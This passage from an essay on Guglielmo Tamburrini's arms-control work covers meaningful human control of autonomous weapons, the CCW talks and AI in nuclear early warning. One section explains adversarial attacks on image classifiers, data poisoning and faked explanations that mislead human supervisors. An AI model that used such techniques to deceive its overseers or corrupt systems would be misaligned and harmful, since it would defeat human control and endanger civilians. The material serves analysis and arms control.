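By then, many campaigners had moved from demanding a ban to demanding meaningful human control, under which people keep a substantive part in decisions to use force. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 and applied it to individual attacks. Diplomats liked the phrase because it is easy to understand and avoids the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. It was also vague enough for governments that disagreed with one another to use. By 2017, little more than two dozen states had endorsed it, and they did not agree on what it required.

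Amoroso and Tamburrini tried to define meaningful human control in a 2019 working paper for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, and developed their proposal in a 2021 article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They derived three roles for people from their deontological arguments and proposed that control is meaningful only if people fill all three.

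A person serves as a "fail-safe actor" by catching the machine's mistakes before they kill civilians. Image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do. Since people and machines make different mistakes, a person can be useful even alongside a machine that is more accurate on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program mistakes 2 in 100 civilian lorries for military ones and a soldier mistakes 5 in 100. If their mistakes are independent and an attack requires both to agree, 1 civilian lorry in 1,000 is at risk (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). The benefit shrinks if the soldier simply trusts the program.

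A person who serves as an "accountability attractor" knows and decides enough about an attack to answer for it in court. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich had argued that commanders can control an autonomous weapon without choosing each target. He held that they have control if the outcome would follow from their order, and would not occur without it, in all relevantly similar situations. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders must then be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. Commanders often cannot be confident of this in a crowded city or among other fast-moving machines.

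As a "moral agency enactor", a person rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect other people's lives, bodies and property. The philosopher Susanne Burri had objected that a robot that kills an enemy soldier is no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she treats the decision to kill as only a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who may lawfully shoot someone can still decide to spare them.

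They then adapted a scale of five levels of control from Sharkey. The 2021 version has the following levels and rules for using them.

| Level | Who does what | When it is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | By default |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack | Only by international agreement, for example for planned attacks on known targets or in places without civilians |
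| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it | Only by international agreement, for purely defensive systems aimed at objects |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

States would write each exception as an if-then rule, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call a bridge rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the required level of human control. In their example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a person must supervise it and be able to override its choices (L4). Learning, swarming and long searches for targets make a weapon less predictable and count in favour of L1 or L2.

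The strict default is the main difference from the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 proposal. The Red Cross wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to allow others under tight conditions. A new weapon that fell under neither prohibition could be used under those conditions, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep it at L1 or L2 until states agreed otherwise.

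### Iron Dome, the Harpy and a missile in between

Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens a protected area. It is defensive, its targets are rockets, and officers choose the area in advance. In 2021, Amoroso and Tamburrini treated it as a candidate for an exception at L4.

The Harpy NG, also Israeli, is a flying munition that searches for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attacks those it finds. If an officer launches one over empty desert in the morning and the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital five hours later, the Harpy may detect the radar without recognising the hospital, and the officer's assessment will be out of date. In 2017, Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted the Harpy at L4, provided that the operator had judged the area and the time frame in advance and could still call off the attack. They did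 not assign it a level in their 2021 article, but they now counted a long search as a reason for strict control and made no exception that covers the Harpy. A person would therefore have to choose each radar before the attack. Because the Harpy is designed to search alone, its users would have to give up the autonomous mode or add a reliable radio link.

Britain's Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for armoured vehicles inside a "kill box" an operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted this mode in 2017 on the same terms as the Harpy. By 2021 they no longer considered it a candidate for an exception, because the missile, not the operator, selects the vehicle. They point out that an earlier version, which had only the autonomous mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that people could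 select targets by laser.

Their view of Iron Dome changed too, and the change is harder to defend. In 2017 they wrote that its operators have only a split second to use their veto, so it is autonomous in practice, and they allowed it at L5. They also worded L4 to exclude vetoes that operators have too little time to use. The later versions prohibit L5 and place Iron Dome at L4, but its operators have no more time than before. So they must either count a veto that nobody can use as control or prohibit a system they want to allow. They could avoid this by allowing L5 for weapons that fire only at rockets and shells, as they did in 2017.

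### Objections to the model

Some critics reject the arguments behind the model. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that anyone who asks governments to give up a potentially transformative technology bears a heavy burden of proof, and that supporters of a ban have not met it. It accepts that security concerns show a need for some regulation, but holds that the deontological arguments rest on dubious premises. This matters because the model's three human roles come from those arguments. The best reply in the 2021 article is that human control also has good consequences, since it ties the speed of attacks to human reactions and so reduces the danger that opposing machines trigger each other and start a war by accident. Someone who rejects the argument from dignity can still accept L1 and L2 for that reason.

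Others object that "meaningful" is too vague to guide anyone. The levels and the default largely meet this objection, because an officer whose weapon is on no agreed list knows that a person must choose the target. The exceptions remain vague, since states would still have to agree on how few civilians there must be for a setting to count as "structured", and whether a stretch of sea with fishing boats in it could qualify.

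The model can also be seen as a ban under another name, and for most attacking weapons it does amount to a ban on autonomous use. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2017 that the stricter the reading of human control, the more weapons it prohibits. In 2021 they replied to this worry that the exceptions leave room for Iron Dome and similar systems, which should reassure the states that own them. But each exception needs international agreement, and a government may doubt that its rivals would agree to one that helped its army.

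AI that recommends targets to people raises a different problem, because it counts as L2, which the model always allows. If a program proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds for each and may accept nearly all of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini know that people tend to trust machines too much. They require systems to give understandable information and reasons for each proposed target, and they want soldiers trained to know where the systems fail. An officer who merely clicks through a list would not meet their standard. But they set no minimum time per decision, so an army could formally comply while its officers controlled very little.

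Compliance would also be difficult to check. The two call for transparency and verification, but they pointed out in 2017 that a simple switch determines whether the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic sentry, fires by itself or waits for a human command. An inspector who examined the sentry in peacetime could not tell which mode its owners would use in war.

### Influence and the UN talks

The model has reached officials mainly through ICRAC and Amoroso. Delegates at the UN expert meeting of August 2019 received the working paper, according to Lexxion's *Daniele Amoroso*. Amoroso later co-wrote a NATO working group's report on human control of AI-based systems, and in 2023 the Italian defence minister appointed him to a commission drafting Italy's manual of military law. These roles show that defence institutions want his advice, but they may not accept the strict default.

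States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but they have not agreed on what this requires. They most recently tried to go further at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and early on 21 November the delegates settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the 128 countries will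 continue talking until 2028.

Because the Geneva talks required consensus, one state's refusal was enough to prevent negotiations on new rules. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, which also requires consensus, one refusal could block an exception and leave the strict default rules in force. But states would first have to adopt a treaty that contains the default. In 2021 Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that this would happen quickly under the Convention, and they mentioned the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which states had negotiated outside it. Løvold now also thinks that supporters of a treaty must look beyond the Convention. They could then proceed without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined, and neither has joined the treaty on mines.

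## Scientists' disarmament groups, military AI and nuclear risk, 2016 to 2026

Tamburrini has also worked for arms control through two older Italian groups concerned mainly with nuclear weapons. In 2016 he joined the Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo (USPID), which scientists founded in 1982, when Cold War tensions were rising again. Its members consider it a moral duty to inform the public about weapons. According to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Unione degli Scienziati Per Il Disarmo*, they supply parliament and government with analyses and have held an international conference in Castiglioncello, Tuscany, every two years since 1985. USPID cooperates with the Pugwash Conferences, an international movement of scientists that shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for its work against nuclear weapons.

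USPID also cooperates with ISODARCO, which the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Carlo Schaerf founded in 1966. ISODARCO runs residential courses where experts from rival countries meet and teach future specialists. Tamburrini is a member, and by 2023 he also sat on USPID's scientific council. His colleagues in these groups included Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist who had led Pugwash from 1989 to 1997; Diego Latella, a computer scientist and for years USPID's national secretary; and Gian Piero Siroli, a physicist at Bologna.

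### The duties of computer scientists

On 13 April 2021 the University of Naples Federico II held a conference on science and the culture of peace in memory of Pietro Greco, a science journalist who had died the previous December. Tamburrini and the Naples sociologist Ilenia Picardi introduced the proceedings in IRIAD Review's *Scienza e Pace* (2022). They took up Greco's idea that science should be a "bridge of peace" because scientists form an international community with common values. Greco saw this idea as the basis of Albert Einstein's appeal to Europeans to make peace at the start of the First World War.

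Scientists also build weapons, so common values are not enough. Picardi and Greco had written a book on how physicists came to terms with Hiroshima. The introduction highlights a more practical proposal by the physicist Alessandro Pascolini, that scientists should find out which military technologies are under development, assess them independently, expose false claims and tell the public about the risks.

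Tamburrini applied this to his own field on 6 December 2023, at a panel in Rome with Giorgio Parisi, winner of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. He said that physicists had taken responsibility after the atomic bomb, and that chemists and biologists had later done the same, helping to bring about treaties against the weapons their sciences made possible. He thought it was now computer scientists' turn. IRIAD Review's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024) records that he wanted them to warn citizens, politicians and diplomats, and to help rival states build trust and limit the military use of computing. He did not ask them to stop their research, which he thought had many valuable uses.

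### How an enemy can mislead a machine and its supervisor

Computer scientists can explain how easily somebody can deceive a system that learns from examples. In his early work with Datteri and Cordeschi, Tamburrini had asked whether such a system would keep working in new surroundings. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (2022), an article for the Center for Science Diplomacy of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini considered an enemy who tries to make it fail.

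Researchers had caused the mistake in the title on purpose, by changing the picture in ways that people hardly notice. A simplified calculation, which is not in the article, shows how this can happen. Suppose a program gives each of a picture's 10,000 pixels a weight of +1 or −1, multiplies each pixel's brightness (from 0 to 1) by its weight, and labels the picture "bus" if the total is above zero. If a photograph scores 50, an attacker who changes every pixel by only 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the total, reduces the score by 100, to −50. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1 point. A program can therefore pass every test with blurred or noisy pictures and still fail against someone who knows which way to change each pixel. Real neural networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

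Such attacks also work outside the laboratory. With a cheap projector, a camera and a computer, researchers changed the lighting on a stop sign so that a program read it as a 30-mph speed limit. An enemy can also "poison" a system by corrupting the data it learns from. *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell’Intelligenza Artificiale* (Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini, 2023) gives the example of spammers who plant messages so that a spam filter learns to treat a certain kind of spam as legitimate. Systems that keep learning while in use are especially vulnerable.

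An attacker can also mislead the person who checks the machine's output as a safeguard. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a truck on a road. The program still recognised the truck, but its explanation module now attributed the answer entirely to the cloudy sky in the background. An officer who relied on such explanations to judge a target identification could reject a correct one or accept a wrong one. Amoroso and colleagues therefore see meaningful human control as both more necessary and harder to achieve. They want a precautionary rule that sets a high standard for human control while the weaknesses of these systems remain uncertain.

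They also support ICRAC's "glass box" proposal for checking compliance. Each weapon would automatically record how its operators took part in every attack, and a treaty organisation could ask for the records if it had good evidence of illegal autonomous use. Inspectors could then check how an army had used a weapon like the Super aEgis II sentry. But the state under suspicion would hold the records, so the method depends on protecting them from forgery and on that state's willingness to hand them over.

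The argument from deception is weaker where people have their own evidence. An officer who can see the truck on a video screen does not need the program's explanation, but still needs time. In *L’IA nell’azione bellica*, Tamburrini (2024) discussed Habsora and Lavender, two systems that the Israeli army reportedly used to propose bombing targets in Gaza in 2023. Officers had to accept, change or reject each proposal. According to anonymous army sources quoted by the magazines +972 and Local Call, officers were pressed by their superiors to keep up with the machine and had no time to examine targets in depth.

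Tamburrini said his analysis assumed these accounts were true. If they were, the officers' control was only nominal. He drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that people in a hurry tend to accept the option in front of them and overlook information they would have to seek out. In 2021, Tamburrini and Amoroso had set no minimum time for approving a target. Now he argued that putting a person between the machine and the attack is not enough, and that commanders have a duty to give their officers the time they need.

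### False alarms of a nuclear attack

Nuclear early warning relies on satellites and radars to detect missile launches, and leaders may have only minutes to decide how to respond. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that only people should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But it also wanted AI to help detect launches and combine data from different sensors, hoping this would weed out false detections and leave more time for the decision.

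Tamburrini criticised the second recommendation in a talk at the Castiglioncello conference on 22 October 2022, and more fully in a 2023 chapter, both titled *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*. He acknowledged that warning systems are hard for outsiders to judge because they are secret, but thought the known weaknesses of the methods were enough to identify some risks. One is that real launches are rare, so a program has few examples to learn from. Engineers can generate artificial examples, but even a program that does well in tests will sometimes be wrong.

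Even rare errors matter here. A hypothetical program that assessed the sensor data once a minute would make 525,600 assessments a year. If it mistakenly reported an attack in one assessment in a million, it would raise a false alarm about every two years. Since real attacks are far rarer, nearly every alarm would be false.

Tamburrini's main reply to the argument about time is that people have to check each alarm, because a mistake could be catastrophic, and checking takes time. If the program saves two minutes of processing but its users need three minutes to decide whether to believe it, they have lost a minute. Opaque programs make such a loss more likely because they do not give reasons that people can quickly assess.

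The alternative is to trust the machine, but then an error could lead to war. Suppose that during a crisis a program misidentifies a harmless reflection as a salvo of missiles. The officers on duty cannot see any missiles, and they cannot find out from the program why it raised the alarm. But they know that it has analysed more data than they could in a lifetime, so they hesitate to dismiss the warning and instead pass it on. The country's leader, fearing that its weapons will be destroyed on the ground, orders their launch before the supposed missiles arrive.

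Something close to the first step happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the engines of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because, as he later said, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Tamburrini told the audience in Rome that everyone should be grateful to Petrov, then asked whether an officer today would dare to overrule a far more powerful machine.

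He also treated the episode as evidence that people have common sense that AI lacks. The contrast fits the image classifiers he was writing about better than today's language models, which might well flag five missiles as an odd first strike. But a system that can sometimes reason this way may not do so reliably, and its users would still have to decide whether to believe its output.

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation if people understand the risks better. The best argument for this is the cross-checking that the US commission proposed. In the invented example, suppose a second kind of sensor gives a false alarm in one assessment in a thousand, independently of the first. A system that requires both to agree will raise a false alarm about once in 1,900 years. Tamburrini's point about checking time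 does not refute this argument, since so few alarms would need checking. But the figure holds only if the sensors fail independently, and they would not if an enemy deceived both at once. Requiring agreement also makes it easier to miss a real attack. Tamburrini asked for a thorough assessment before anyone accepts the commission's advice, but did not call for an outright ban on AI in early warning.

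### Cyberattacks, submarines and faked leaders

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without being used in early warning. In 2018 the US government declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilian infrastructure and on the nuclear command and control system. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said in 2020 that a cyberattack could count as such an attack if its physical effects were comparable to those of a major conventional attack.

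Tamburrini pointed out in his chapter that no known cyberattack on civilians had come close. An attack on a Ukrainian power company in 2015 cut off more than 200,000 customers for up to six hours, and one in 2021 shut an important American fuel pipeline for a few days. He thought such attacks had stayed small partly because hackers needed skilled manual work to find flaws, write tools and explore each network. AI could do more of this work and make attacks faster and more destructive. In 2022 he described this largely as a prospect, and noted that the winner of a 2016 contest for automated hacking systems had been much weaker than human specialists. AI has become far better at hacking since then, so his warning now carries more weight.

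An attack on military networks could cause escalation even if it did little physical damage. Latella and colleagues warned that the United States might connect its conventional and nuclear command systems as it modernised them. If a hacker then broke into the shared network to disrupt conventional forces, the American government might think the aim was to disable its nuclear weapons. In his 2022 talk, Tamburrini added that a third party could fake an attack to set two nuclear powers against each other.

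His other worries concern deterrence, which relies on each side believing that the other could and would strike back. Missile submarines are hard to find, which helps guarantee that a country could strike back after an attack. The Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American surface vessel, is meant to trail submarines for up to three months. If such vessels made submarines easy to track, countries might fear losing their missile submarines in a surprise attack. This danger may be distant, since the Australian study he cited expected submarines to become easy to detect only by the 2050s.

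Faked videos could make a leader seem irrational and so make the leader's threats less credible. But governments have other ways to find out what a foreign leader has said, so such videos seem more likely to inflame the public than to deceive a military command. A nuclear power that was losing to an enemy with better autonomous weapons might also threaten nuclear war to avoid defeat.

Tamburrini concluded that these dangers give new reasons for nuclear disarmament. A defender of deterrence could accept much of his analysis but conclude only that nuclear powers should protect their networks better and keep AI out of them. His conclusion is stronger if such protection is bound to fail or if rivals cannot trust each other to keep AI out.

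### The limits he proposes

In his 2022 talk, Tamburrini proposed more limited steps for the meantime. He endorsed the American commission's advice that the United States should publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. He also wanted a ban on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, including nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. He called for governments to set up permanent forums, with computer scientists taking part, to discuss how AI affects crises. He also saw a peaceful use for AI in helping to monitor nuclear arsenals and check that states keep to their treaties.

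The first proposal has made some progress. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, regards this as a sign of growing international consensus. But the agreement does not remove the danger that Tamburrini saw in early warning, because a human leader could still order a launch in response to a false alarm.

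### Retirement and work since 2024

Tamburrini was still a full professor during the Rome panel in December 2023. By November 2024 he had retired, according to the announcement of his lecture *Militarization of AI* at the Institute of Philosophy in Zagreb. Its abstract says that military research and battlefield experiments are eroding proposals to preserve human control, even as the need for such control grows. He remains a research associate at Naples and is a faculty fellow of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society in Turin.

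Tamburrini has continued to work with his colleagues in the disarmament groups. In September 2025 the research institute Archivio Disarmo and USPID completed a report on military AI and its regulation, with support from the Italian foreign ministry. He wrote the first chapter, *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (2025), and Siroli and Latella also contributed. On 2 October Tamburrini lectured on *Artificial Intelligence and the erosion of human control on warfare* (2025) at a summer school of the Scuola Normale Superiore, a university in Pisa.

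Calogero died in 2026, and on 25 June the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei, Italy's national academy of sciences, held a meeting on nuclear proliferation in his memory. Latella and Tamburrini were scheduled to give a joint talk on AI and cyber vulnerabilities in command and control. According to the abstracts in the academy's *Proliferazione/ non-proliferazione nucleare, oggi (ricordando Francesco Calogero)* (2026), Latella was to use official American documents to show how exposed military computer systems are and how this affects nuclear stability. Tamburrini was to trace the dangers of military AI to the limits of the systems and the mental limits of the people who supervise them, and to discuss why diplomats had failed to agree on rules.
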